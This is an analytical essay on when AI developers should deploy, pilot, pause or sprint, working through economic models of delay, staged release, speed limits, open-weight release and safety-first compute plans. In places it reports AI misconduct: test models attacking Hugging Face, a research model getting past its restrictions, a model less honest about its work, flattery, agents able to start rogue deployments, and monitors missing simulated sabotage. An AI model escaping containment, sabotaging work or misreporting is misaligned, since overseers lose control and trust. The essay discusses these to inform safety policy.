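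In their numerical illustration, the new technology has a 20 percent chance of leading to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back to the old one, and the damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. If the new one grows by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years, compared with almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 percent.

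It can make sense to deploy a technology more slowly when it is more capable, for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of it.

The size of this effect depends heavily on the assumed discount and growth rates. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 percent a year, barely above the faster growth rate of 3.8 percent. Permanent damage therefore counts about seven times as heavily as it does at 2.6 percent growth (1/0.002 compared with 1/0.014). The result also holds only if the damage would exceed the technology's benefits. In sectors where it would be smaller, faster growth should speed up adoption.

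Under the model, a developer has little reason to delay for six weeks. At the assumed rate of learning, six weeks without a disaster would reduce the 20 percent estimate only to 19.9 percent. A short delay is worthwhile only if the developer learns much more than that, so it needs particular tests to run during the delay.

Acemoglu and Lensman's more robust point is that companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too early, and sometimes in the wrong sectors first. For example, AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A tax based on each sector's potential harm could correct this. If that is impractical, a regulator could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it looks safer.

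### When only use reveals the harm

In the example above, tests would reveal any flaw while the developer waited. If a flaw can be found only through use, the developer learns nothing by waiting. Deploying in the second period is then worth 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 6, so deploying immediately is better whenever r exceeds 6/14, or about 0.43. If tests during the wait would reveal a flaw half the time, waiting is worth 7 and the threshold is 0.50.

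Even the figure of 6 makes waiting look better than it is, because the example ends before the flaw can cause its second, larger harm. Over a longer period, a developer that learns nothing by waiting just faces the same risk later, so it should either deploy now or not deploy at all.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, builds a two-period model on this assumption. Let b be the benefit of full adoption in each period, d the damage if the technology is harmful, μ the chance that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. The damage is larger than the benefit. If society can fully reverse adoption, adopting immediately is worth

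b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

because society keeps using the technology only if the first period reveals no harm. This is positive when

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

The January 2024 version of the paper has a minus sign in the denominator, but the derivation gives a plus. With b = 10, d = 40 and δ = 0.9, society should adopt the technology if the chance of harm is below 39 percent. If it couldn't learn anything from use, the limit would be 25 percent. The extra risk is worth taking because society learns in the first period whether to continue.

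Gans compares this with learning in a laboratory, where tests reveal harm without anyone adopting the technology. The table shows how learning changes adoption in the first period, compared with a world without learning.

| What reveals the harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Adopt sooner | Adopt less if harm seems unlikely, but sometimes more if it seems likely |
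| Laboratory tests | No change | Adopt less if harm seems unlikely, otherwise no change |

With the same numbers and irreversible adoption, a planner who puts the chance of harm at 20 percent should begin with about 69 percent of full adoption. If the chance is 27 percent, adoption wouldn't be worthwhile without learning, but the planner should still begin with about 45 percent of full adoption to learn.

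Gans recommends adoption by nearly half of society as an experiment, a scale that few people would describe that way. The recommendation comes from his assumption that the chance of detecting harm equals the share of society that has adopted the technology, so a trial covering 1 percent of society would detect harm only 1 percent of the time. In practice, a small trial can quickly reveal a common fault, but even a much larger one can miss a rare fault or a harm that only appears at scale.

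The argument for earlier adoption is most convincing for social effects. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Laboratory tests can measure whether a chatbot writes a good essay, but not how schools will change their exams or whether students will stop studying. Gans is mainly concerned with harms like these, which resemble those of earlier information technology. His argument doesn't apply to a danger that could kill thousands of people the first time it appears.

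### What a pilot adds

Testing the system on a small group can be better than both full deployment and waiting. In the flawed-system example, if only use reveals the flaw and r is 0.5, full deployment is worth 7 and waiting is worth 6. A pilot with a tenth of the users produces a tenth of the benefits and harms.

A pilot that is certain to reveal any flaw is worth 7.9: 0.6 from the first period plus 8 from a safe system in the second, minus an average of 0.7 for failed withdrawals from the small group. If the pilot reveals a flaw only a tenth of the time, its value falls to 5.65, which is less than the value of waiting, because the developer will usually give a flawed system to everyone.

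In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments over a pause because experiments may reveal harms while it is still possible to limit them. This is good advice if the harm can show up in a small group. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles suggest that a regulator should first decide whether an algorithm can be released directly or needs a restricted trial, then use the results of any trial to choose between release and withdrawal. They reject a tax on expected harm as a complete solution, partly because regulators can't observe what developers believe about the risks.

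Tewari cites a warning from earlier research that proceeding in steps doesn't automatically give a company an option. The company must also have limited its possible losses and have a real choice at the next step. A staged release doesn't meet these conditions if the developer has already promised customers the full product on a fixed date.

### A speed limit that responds to evidence

Most decisions about AI involve both kinds of learning. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them in a model of a firm that can increase the scale of a technology but never reduce it. The firm learns as the scale grows and as time passes, and it may know more than the regulator. It also has more reason than the public to go ahead, either because others bear much of the harm or because it gets a disproportionate share of the gains.

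Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best possible worst-case outcome, whatever the firm knows and however far its interests diverge from the public's. The regulator caps the technology's scale at each date and adjusts later caps as evidence comes in. It sets each cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information.

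If the firm knows no more than the regulator, the regulator can't do better than its own preferred path. If the firm goes more slowly than the cap allows, it has probably seen a reason for caution. Because the firm is more eager than the regulator, a reason strong enough to slow it should also persuade the regulator. The public therefore benefits from the firm's private knowledge without the firm having to reveal it.

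Among the rules with this guarantee, an adaptive speed limit is also the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. Under other rules, a firm that expects the regulator to change the rule might stop early or keep going just to influence the next one. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that the speed limit still works if extra time also lets people develop protections.

Staged deployment looks much like an adaptive speed limit, with a gate before each increase in scale. But in the model, someone other than the firm sets the cap. If a developer sets its own, the more eager party chooses the limit and the guarantee no longer holds. A regulator would also have to estimate the benefits, the harms and the initial chance of danger before setting a cap, so the theorem gives the kind of rule to use but not a safe speed.

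### Whom does withholding delay?

In Commey's model of open-weight release, waiting helps only if defenders can protect themselves before attackers get a similar capability elsewhere. No one in the model learns more about the danger by waiting. Commey compares keeping a model on the developer's servers, giving it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publishing the weights immediately with safeguards, and publishing them immediately with few restrictions.

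Early access for defenders works only if they install their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the weights become public. Let m be the rate per year at which defenders finish, a the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and T the length of early access in years. The chance that a typical defender finishes first is

m/(m + a) × (1 − e^(−(m + a)T)).

Commey's baseline has m = 2.5 and a = 0.95, so a year of early access succeeds about 70 percent of the time and three months about 42 percent. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, a year of early access succeeds 11 percent of the time. Extending access beyond a year barely helps, because attackers will usually have found a substitute by then.

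Early access followed by publication performs best in the baseline, slightly ahead of publishing immediately with safeguards. Commey also tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|
| Publish immediately with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Give defenders early access, then publish | 31.3% |
| Keep the model on the developer's servers | 18.3% |
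| Publish immediately with few restrictions | 6.8% |

When Commey used a narrower range of assumptions, keeping the model on the developer's servers was best in 7.7 percent of combinations, and with a wider range it was best in 32.3 percent. The result also depends heavily on the number of unskilled attackers. Keeping the model on the developer's servers was best in only 2.5 percent of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for such misuse, but in 38.2 percent in the highest quarter. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities.

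When Hugging Face was attacked, restrictions on commercial AI models slowed its defenders. Its staff wanted to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 records of the attackers' actions, but the commercial services blocked the requests because the records contained real attack code. The staff completed the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on their own computers. Commey cautions that publishing more weights wouldn't necessarily have prevented the attack. A developer could also help defenders without publishing weights, by giving known security teams a quick way around its filters.

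### Why the models disagree

| Model | What people learn from | Can they reverse use? | Can others get the technology elsewhere? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time | In some sectors | No | Adopt gradually |
| Gans | Use, or laboratory tests | He considers both cases | No | Adopt sooner if only use reveals harm and use is reversible |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Time and use | No | No | Cap the scale and adjust the cap as evidence arrives |
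| Commey | Nobody learns more about the danger | Not after publishing the weights | Yes | Compare how long attackers and defenders are delayed |

Developers have learned about risks through both testing and deployment. OpenAI determined whether Astra's hacking ability was Critical through further evaluations, without relying on customer use. The flattery in the GPT-4o update became obvious only in public use, and OpenAI might have learned nothing from another month of the same standard tests.

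The models therefore lead to different advice partly because they suit different dangers. Delaying release for several weeks can teach experts a lot about a hacking ability they can measure in isolation, and releasing that ability could do permanent damage. By contrast, an annoying habit in a chatbot shows up quickly in use, and the developer can usually correct it within days. Emotional dependence is harder to classify, because laboratory tests may miss it and it may do lasting harm before it shows up in use. For emotional dependence, expanding access slowly while tracking the same users for months makes more sense than either a long laboratory delay or an immediate general release.

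Rivals also change the value of waiting. In the two-period example, suppose that a rival will release a similar system if this developer waits, and that the rival's withdrawal works only 30 percent of the time. Waiting is then worth 14 × 0.3 = 4.2 to the public instead of 8, so releasing would be better if this developer's own withdrawal works more than 30 percent of the time.

If a developer and its rival both release their systems, the public may face the harm from both, unless one release replaces the other. A developer that waits can also learn from what happens to its rival's customers, which gives each company a reason to let the other go first. The public still bears the harm from the first release, so letting a rival go first is no substitute for an agreement that both will wait.

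### What developers could measure

A developer can run drills to estimate how reliably it can withdraw a model, and it can measure how much more users get done with a new model than with the old one. It can also check at what stage it found earlier faults. Suppose it found 40 serious faults in its last few models, 24 in tests before release, 10 in limited release and 6 after general release. Its engineers could then estimate how many of the last 16 an extra month of testing would have caught. If it would have caught only 2, a similar delay probably won't reveal much next time, but if it would have caught 12, the company has been releasing its models too early. The count leaves out faults that nobody has found yet, so it will make testing look somewhat better than it is.

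Researchers can partly measure the availability of substitutes. Commey reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models match the hacking performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. This gives a rough idea of how long restricting a closed model can keep its hacking ability scarce. It doesn't show how quickly a particular criminal group could put an open model to use.

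Commey lists six quantities that the release model needs but nobody has measured. Developers could investigate some of them, such as how often their filters block legitimate security work and how long defenders take to install protections once they have access. They would find it much harder to estimate how long attackers need to find a substitute or how many people would attack only if a model were public. Commey suggests that a developer should state in advance what would make it reconsider its decision, such as a foreign model being released or defenders failing to install the promised fixes.

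The chance that a system has a serious hidden flaw is often the least reliable estimate, and it can determine whether it is better to wait or deploy. The table uses the two-period example again and assumes that tests during the wait are certain to reveal any flaw.

| Chance that the system is harmful | How reliable withdrawal must be to justify deploying immediately |
|---|---|
| 10% | Deploying is better even if withdrawal never works |
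| 20% | Above 57% |
| 30% | Above 81% |
| 40% | Above 93% |
| 50% | Waiting is at least as good even if withdrawal always works |

Few testers could tell a 10 percent chance of an unfamiliar flaw from a 20 percent chance. A developer can make the problem easier by using what it has measured to calculate how high the chance of harm can be before waiting is better. If its drills suggest that it would notice the harm and withdraw the system 80 percent of the time, that threshold is about 29 percent. Its staff and outside reviewers then only have to debate whether the chance is above or below the threshold.

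## Should a developer advance quickly and then pause, or do the safety work first?

A developer that wants extra time for safety can build the more capable model quickly and study it before wide deployment, or it can do the safety work on existing models and build the stronger one later. OpenAI came close to the first approach when it trained GPT-6.1 Astra and then held it back, and Anthropic chose the second when it delayed pretraining. Bostrom argues for a late pause. In Gan's model, the safety work should usually come first.

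### The case for a late pause

The calculation behind Bostrom's 97 percent limit included only two options, launching now or never launching. His multiphase model adds two periods. Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he deliberately leaves loose, is ready to deploy. Phase 2 is a pause between that point and large-scale deployment.

During Phase 1, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over to the real one. Once the real system exists, they can test it, change it and use its abilities in their own research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall". Progress then slows as researchers solve the easier problems, so he divides the pause into four parts.

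| Phase | What researchers do | Safety progress | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study weaker systems | Moderate | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years |
| 2a | Test and reshape the real system while raising its capabilities slowly | Very rapid | Weeks to months |
| 2b | Continue with the help of advanced AI tools | Fast | About a year |
| 2c | Work on the harder problems that remain | About as in Phase 1 | Several years |
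| 2d | Do fundamental research or design new kinds of system | Very slow | No limit |

He tries starting risks from 1 to 99 percent, assuming a 3 percent discount rate, diminishing value from extra years of life, and life twice as good after a successful launch. For a wide range of starting risks, it is best to pause for months or a few years after AGI arrives.

His simplest timing formula helps to explain this. It ignores discounting and counts all years of life equally. People die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. If safety work removes a fraction g of the launch risk each year, the risk decays at the rate r = −ln(1 − g). Waiting a little longer then increases average life expectancy as long as the launch risk p satisfies

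p > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Suppose safety work removes risk at 90 percent a year for the first three months, 50 percent a year for the next twelve months, and 10 percent a year after that (these rates are invented). Waiting is then worthwhile while p is above 1.0 percent in the first period, 3.4 percent in the second, and 18.6 percent in the third.

| Risk when AGI is ready | Best pause | Risk at launch |
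|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1% |
| 5% | 3 months | 2.8% |
| 20% | 15 months | 5.6% |
| 50% | 15 months | 14% |
| 80% | About 3 years | 19% |

Several of these pauses end exactly when safety progress slows. In the 20 percent case, another year of work would reduce the risk by only about 0.6 percentage points, while about 2.5 percent of people would die during that year. This is a reason to launch only if one accepts Bostrom's way of valuing lives, since a 5.6 percent chance of killing everyone is still enormous.

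If the decision-maker can also shorten Phase 1, Bostrom finds that it often should, a strategy he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A year spent early in Phase 2 improves safety more than a year in Phase 1, so hurrying through Phase 1 leaves time for the more useful pause without delaying the benefits as much.

In another version, researchers test the system each time they have reduced its risk by a further fifth, and its chance of failing each test equals its current risk. If the risk stayed constant, a system with a 20 percent risk would pass five tests in a row 33 percent of the time, and one with a 10 percent risk would do so 59 percent of the time. Five passes would therefore hardly distinguish the two. They would almost rule out a system with a 95 percent risk, which would pass all five about once in 3 million attempts. Bostrom concludes that a developer should decide in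 advance how test results will affect the launch, rather than fix a date.

The main weakness of the multiphase model is that the AI catastrophe can happen only at launch, so researchers can study AGI for a year without it escaping or sabotaging their work. Bostrom does consider a world that becomes more dangerous when AGI is near, and finds that doubling the death rate shortens the best pause only modestly. But the attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was still testing. If the most dangerous period begins when researchers first run the system, reaching that point quickly is much less attractive.

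### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could be worse than none. If it comes too early, people may decide it achieved nothing and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. Regulators might demand paperwork that displaces useful safety research. AI development might also move to less careful companies, uncooperative states or, if governments exempt national security, the military.

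Bostrom raises further possible dangers of a long pause without estimating how likely they are. The pause could give people more time to misuse existing AI before better AI is available to defend against that misuse. The body that enforces it could become oppressive, and a temporary ban could become permanent as officials keep finding reasons to wait.

He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up part of its lead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he thinks such leads last only a few months, so most of the pauses in the table above would need an agreement or a law, which brings back many of the problems he lists. A government could let developers continue only if they met safety standards, but he doubts it could define them precisely enough. Closely matched rivals could also agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let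 inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

### When another month is worth the wait

Damon Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom cites, gives a simple condition for when to stop waiting. Delay pays while the risk it removes exceeds the risk of waiting. More exactly, if s is the chance that a launch succeeds, waiting is better as long as

(monthly increase in s)/s > monthly hazard while waiting.

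Suppose that launching now has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and another month of research would reduce this to 9.5 percent. The chance of success would rise from 90 to 90.5 percent, so the month is worthwhile only if the risk of catastrophe while waiting is below about 0.55 percent. If the developer's existing models create a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each month, it should launch, unless it can first make those models safer or switch them off.

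The answer depends heavily on which dangers count. Binder weighs the launch risk against the risk that humanity dies out from other causes, whereas Bostrom also counts ordinary deaths. If the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best delay under Bostrom's simple formula is about eight months. If only extinction matters and the risk of it from other causes is 0.1 percent a year, the best delay is 29 years, until the launch risk falls below 1 percent.

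### A sprint compared with steady progress

In both models, the danger comes from the launch, so they omit the danger of running the finished AI system while researchers study it. To include that danger, suppose that a system's capability rises from 0 to 1 and that its state hazard each month is h times its capability. One developer makes steady progress for six months. Its system's average capability is one half, so the total state hazard over that period is 6 × ½ × h = 3h.

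Another developer reaches the same capability in a two-month sprint of faster research, after which it intends to pause. It accumulates only 1h during the sprint, but then operates the finished model for four months.

| Plan | During development | During the pause | Total after six months | Probability of catastrophe if h = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 3h | None | 3h | 5.8% |
| Sprint, then operate the model | 1h | 4h | 5h | 9.5% |
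| The same, but study halves the hazard | 1h | 2h | 3h | 5.8% |
| Sprint, then switch the model off | 1h | 0 | 1h | 2.0% |

To break even with steady progress, the sprinting developer has to cut the hazard by half on average over the pause. If its safety knowledge builds at a constant rate, the hazard has to fall by about 33 percent each month and be 80 percent lower by the end of the pause.

The calculation assumes that step hazard is the same at both speeds and that the steady developer learns nothing about safety. Either assumption could make the sprint look too good, because a rushed developer may make more mistakes and a slower one can study each intermediate model. The sprint also does worse if danger is concentrated near the top of the capability range. If state hazard is proportional to the square of capability, steady progress accumulates 2h and the sprint about 4.7h, so study has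 to reduce the hazard during the pause by two-thirds for the sprint to match steady progress.

On the other hand, the comparison stops at month six. By then the developer that advanced quickly may have a much safer model than its rival, which is an advantage in every later month.

Switching the model off looks best by far, but it limits what researchers can learn. They can examine the stored weights and training records, but every experiment that runs the model brings back some of the hazard. If they run it for a quarter of the pause, the total is 2h, which is still less than for steady progress. A sprint therefore makes most sense if researchers can learn a lot from short, well-contained experiments and the developer can keep the model off the rest of the time.

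### The case for doing safety work first

Gan models the period between AI that fully automates programming and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months. A developer normally gives 45 percent of its compute (its chips and the data centres that run them) to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research.

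Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects every later model:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of progress × speed) × e^(−S).

Each increase of 0.69 in S halves the hazard. When safety research gets its normal 5 percent of compute, a month of it removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Giving safety research all the compute makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the compute used.

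The timing matters because danger grows so quickly. Just operating the first model carries a hazard of about 0.002 a month, while the total hazard reaches 1.2 a month at the end of the full-speed path. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Studying the first model is therefore cheap, and what researchers learn protects everything that follows. Gan values a short delay as

hazard saved per month of delay = (knowledge gained per month × hazard still ahead) − hazard of operating the current model.

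This applies Binder's reasoning to a whole path of development. At the start, a month is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117 of cumulative hazard. Its value falls as capability rises and becomes negative shortly before month 16, when the current model is already very dangerous and little of the path remains to protect.

Gan therefore studies a policy called "learn-then-replay". The developer first devotes all its compute to safety research for up to a year. It then follows its original development path, with every milestone a year late.

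### Why a late start needs less compute

During that year, the developer's stock of chips keeps growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so after a year the developer has four times as much. The original plan gave half of its compute to capability research. To follow the same plan a year late, the developer needs the same absolute amount, which is now

½ × ¼ = ⅛ of the total.

The other seven-eighths can go to safety research while development catches up with the old schedule. The developer has a much larger safety budget than it would have had at full speed, and its capability research is no slower than originally planned.

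Gan asks whether this could meet two conditions at once. The combined hazard from three companies must not exceed about 0.049 a month, or roughly 1.6 percent each, and no milestone can arrive more than a year late, because a rival might otherwise take the lead. Without protection, operating the final model would carry a hazard about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes at least 2.9 months with all compute devoted to it, so the research takes at least about 17 months. The developer has 30 months, but it also has to build the model in that time.

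| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Probability of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare compute into safety | 31% lower | 8% | 13% |
| The same | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then give customers 39% of compute | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

The second row uses the lowest productivity at which both promises still hold under the policy. No policy can satisfy both if productivity is more than about 43 percent below the assumed value. It is unknown whether any policy can do so between these two levels.

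The 13 percent loss includes 30 months in which customers receive nothing. The five-year figure is low because services become much more valuable later. At full speed, the first two years provide only about 7 percent of the five-year total. A real company would struggle to survive those 30 months, and without revenue it could hardly pay to quadruple its compute each year. Gan acknowledges that his model takes the growth of compute as given. The policy in the last row loses less and is more realistic, but it still serves no customers for the first 7.5 months.

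### What the 8 percent rests on

The figures of 8 and 75 percent follow from judgments in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. For the sake of example, the forecasting group supposes that the full-speed path takes a year and a half and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that a good risk assessment system could reduce that chance to around 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. Nobody measured these numbers, and the group says it is highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe.

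Gan uses the same example to estimate how productive safety research is, assuming that a year's pause at the start caused the fall from 75 to 40 percent. This assumption favours early safety work. The AI Futures Project itself thinks extra time is more valuable later, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research and governance. If most of the improvement came from that later work, research on the first model would be less productive than Gan assumes.

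He does test cases that favour a later pause. In these cases, the developer stops capability research for 12 months, moves that compute to safety research and then resumes its original path. In some versions, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, or half of early safety knowledge stops being useful as capability rises.

| Productivity by the end | Early knowledge that stays useful | Best month to start the pause |
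|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 |
| Tripled | All | 0 |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 |
| Tripled | Half | 9.2 |

Even in the last case, waiting until month 9.2 reduces the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent. The best start time also depends heavily on how long the full-speed path takes. If it takes 36 months instead of 18, the best start in the third case moves from month 2.1 to month 21.3.

A cap on monthly danger can also move the pause later. In the case where productivity triples and half of early knowledge fades, a combined cap of 0.15 a month means the pause must start between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause produces too little knowledge that would still protect the final models, and by month 15.8 the developer reaches the cap.

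These comparisons also assume that the danger ends when the strongest model is complete. Bostrom assumes nearly the opposite, that the danger comes when people deploy the finished system. If Gan's final model stayed dangerous for years, late research could prevent far more danger, and he accepts that a late delay can be worthwhile in that case. Gan and Bostrom recommend different orders partly because they assume the catastrophe would happen at different times.

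### Four ways to slow development

The AI Futures Project proposes four rules that the American government could use to slow frontier companies. The government would generally start with the simplest rule and move towards the most precise, using only one of the two middle rules.

| Rule | Example | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All compute serves outside customers | Companies can prepare training data and improve efficiency for later |
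| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Companies may avoid using secret but relevant code in safety research |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors have to decide which work counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | Assessors have to estimate a risk that nobody can measure |

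The second rule uses publication to discourage cheating, which an inspector would struggle to detect because much research improves both safety and capability. A company that has to publish its work pays for any capability research while its rivals share the benefits. The AI Futures Project would begin with about 5 percent for safety research, and increase this only if the published work improved safety without advancing capabilities too much.

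Under the risk cap, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's plans for the coming period. A company could meet the cap by slowing down, using a safer design, monitoring its models more closely or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. The AI Futures Project considers this the best rule if assessors are competent, because companies would gain from reducing danger rather than merely from being slow. It worries that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a government could use the subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked.

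The cap also fits the group's view that slowing down matters most late in development. A company could move fairly freely while its models were weak, then slow down as the danger approached the limit. Fixed shares of compute, by contrast, add most of their extra time while capability is low.

Gan tested versions of these rules under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. The minimum shares reduced the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points. The cap had the widest range, from a reduction of 74 points to an increase of 24, and the rule about older models ranged from a reduction of 36 to an increase of 12. The cap and the rule about older models can both hold a developer back when its models are already dangerous, which helps only if researchers use the time well. If safety research achieves nothing, even the minimum shares increase the risk by 5.4 points. Gan tested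 only fixed versions of each rule, so a better-designed cap might do better, but its success depends more on what researchers learn late in development.

### Does a pause store up a sudden jump?

Critics of pauses often argue that chips and algorithms keep improving while companies wait, so when the pause ends, AI could advance much faster than if nobody had paused. Bostrom includes this among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that society would have had less experience living with weaker systems.

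This effect is large in Gan's model. Suppose a developer pauses for a year at the start and then returns half of its compute to capability research. It now has four times as much compute, which at first doubles the speed of research. The final model arrives only 5.2 months late, so the developer makes up more than half of the year it paused.

Whether moving faster after a pause is dangerous depends on how step hazard responds to speed. Gan assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed, so the total step hazard is the same at any speed. Under that assumption, a year's pause at the start reduces the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. Waiting with the weak first model adds 0.03 to cumulative hazard, but passing through the more dangerous stages faster subtracts 0.20. If the pause starts at month 12.8, the current model is dangerous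 enough that the two effects cancel, and a later pause increases the risk.

The result reverses if moving faster makes each advance more dangerous. For example, if step hazard rose with the square of speed but was unchanged on the full-speed path, faster progress after the early pause would add about 0.28 of step hazard. The early pause would then raise the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 78 percent.

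The objection is strongest against long pauses with no limit on what happens afterwards. At Gan's rate of growth, compute would increase by about 19 percent and research speed by about 9 percent during a six-week delay like Anthropic's, which is too little to cause a dramatic jump.

A developer can also avoid the jump by continuing to limit its capability research after the pause, as in learn-then-replay. That would take unusual restraint, because the company would have four times its former compute and its investors would want it to use that compute to make up the lost year. An agreement to pause should therefore also limit how fast the developer can advance afterwards, preferably with a limit that an outside body can enforce.

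### How much safety research achieves, and when

The better order depends on how much danger a month of safety research removes at each stage of development. Suppose a developer faces a cumulative hazard of 0.1 before its next model is complete and 0.3 afterwards. A month of study now would remove 10 percent of the earlier hazard but only 5 percent of the later one, because half of what researchers learn won't apply to the new model. In total, the month would remove 0.025 of hazard and add 0.002 through exposure to the current model, for a net reduction of 0.023.

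In this example, where all the numbers are invented, a month of study after the new model is complete would remove 30 percent of the remaining 0.3 risk, or 0.09. If running the model during that month adds a risk of 0.05, the net gain is 0.04, and the later study is better. If poor containment raises the added risk to 0.10, the later study does more harm than good. A developer therefore needs good containment before it can benefit from Bostrom's safety windfall.

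This suggests that isolation, monitoring and shut-off systems should come first, since they make it less dangerous to study the next model. Work on a model's particular faults often has to wait until the model exists. For example, OpenAI couldn't have discovered beforehand that GPT-6.1 Astra would be less honest about its work than its predecessor. A developer therefore has good reason to delay training until containment is ready, and to pause again between training and wide use.

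Early work on containment won't transfer perfectly either, as OpenAI found when a research model got past its August restrictions. Developers could measure part of this problem by testing old safeguards, unchanged, against each new model. If a monitor caught 95 percent of simulated sabotage attempts by the old model but only 80 percent by the new one, four times as many would get through. A developer that found such a drop for several models in a row would have strong evidence that it needs to do much of its safety work, and use much of its delay, after the new model exists.

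## When can a short development sprint be undone?

A developer that sprints and then pauses is counting on being able to go back if the new model proves too dangerous. To undo the sprint, the developer must delete the model and also end up in a position no more dangerous than the one it left, which depends partly on what others have learned in the meantime. Suppose that before the sprint, nobody else could have built the model for another year. If a rival can build it within six months after the developer deletes it, the sprint has made everyone less safe.

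### What remains after the model is gone

The weights are the easiest product of a sprint to delete, as long as every copy stayed on computers the developer controls. To be sure of that, the developer needs transfer records good enough to rule out theft, because a theft may not set off an alarm.

What the staff learned during the sprint is much harder to remove than the model. Suppose the sprint uses 900 units of computing on experiments, most of which fail, and 100 on the training run that works. After the developer deletes the model, anyone who knows the method can rebuild it with 100 units instead of 1,000.

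Methods spread when employees change jobs, and rivals learn which research is worth funding just by hearing that something works. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish used a similar argument to defend keeping details of the company's research secret, saying that publishing what drives its progress "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks that simple ideas in AI research have often gone unnoticed for years (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*). Once someone finds such an idea, it may take only minutes to explain.

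The new model may also have helped build other things before the developer deletes it. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so removing everything one model contributed could be an enormous job. Later models trained on the deleted model's answers might share its faults.

Safety tools can inherit faults too. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarises an experiment by Raffaello Fornasiere and colleagues on activation oracles, which are models trained to read another model's internal activity and describe it in words. The researchers built one oracle from a model fixated on Italian food and another from a model fixated on military submarines. Each oracle caught the other model's fixation but tended to miss its own. The same pattern appeared in 20 models with secret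 words. These quirks were harmless and artificial, so dangerous faults may behave differently. But a developer that built its safety tools from the sprint's model could delete that model and still have a tool that misses its worst fault.

A sprint can also provoke rivals to speed up. Suppose the leading developer is ahead by three months of ordinary progress. It sprints for two months at double speed, and its closest rival doubles its speed in response. Both gain four months' worth of progress, so the gap between their models stays the same. But at its new speed, the rival can close that gap in six weeks instead of three months. The leader can't make the rival slow down again by deleting the model it built during the sprint.

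Customers and investors may also resist undoing the sprint. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, WPXI reports, and shareholders who bought in expecting growth won't welcome a decision to abandon its best model. A developer can reduce this pressure by keeping the sprint's model out of its products and sales forecasts until it decides whether to keep the model.

Finally, ending a sprint doesn't undo the harm done during it. OpenAI couldn't undo the attack on Hugging Face by stopping its agents. Some future harms might continue after the developer switches the model off. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Dario Amodei warned in September that, within 6 to 12 months, misaligned agents might be able to create persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

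### Conditions for an undoable sprint

The following list is a synthesis. Each condition has some support, but nobody has tested the combination.

1. The weights stay on secured computers. Anthropic considered this important enough to delay training its next model while it improved the protection of the weights.
2. The new model has no access to the outside world. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without people's knowledge.
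3. The new model does no work on its successor. The experiment with activation oracles shows how a fault can survive in something built from the model.
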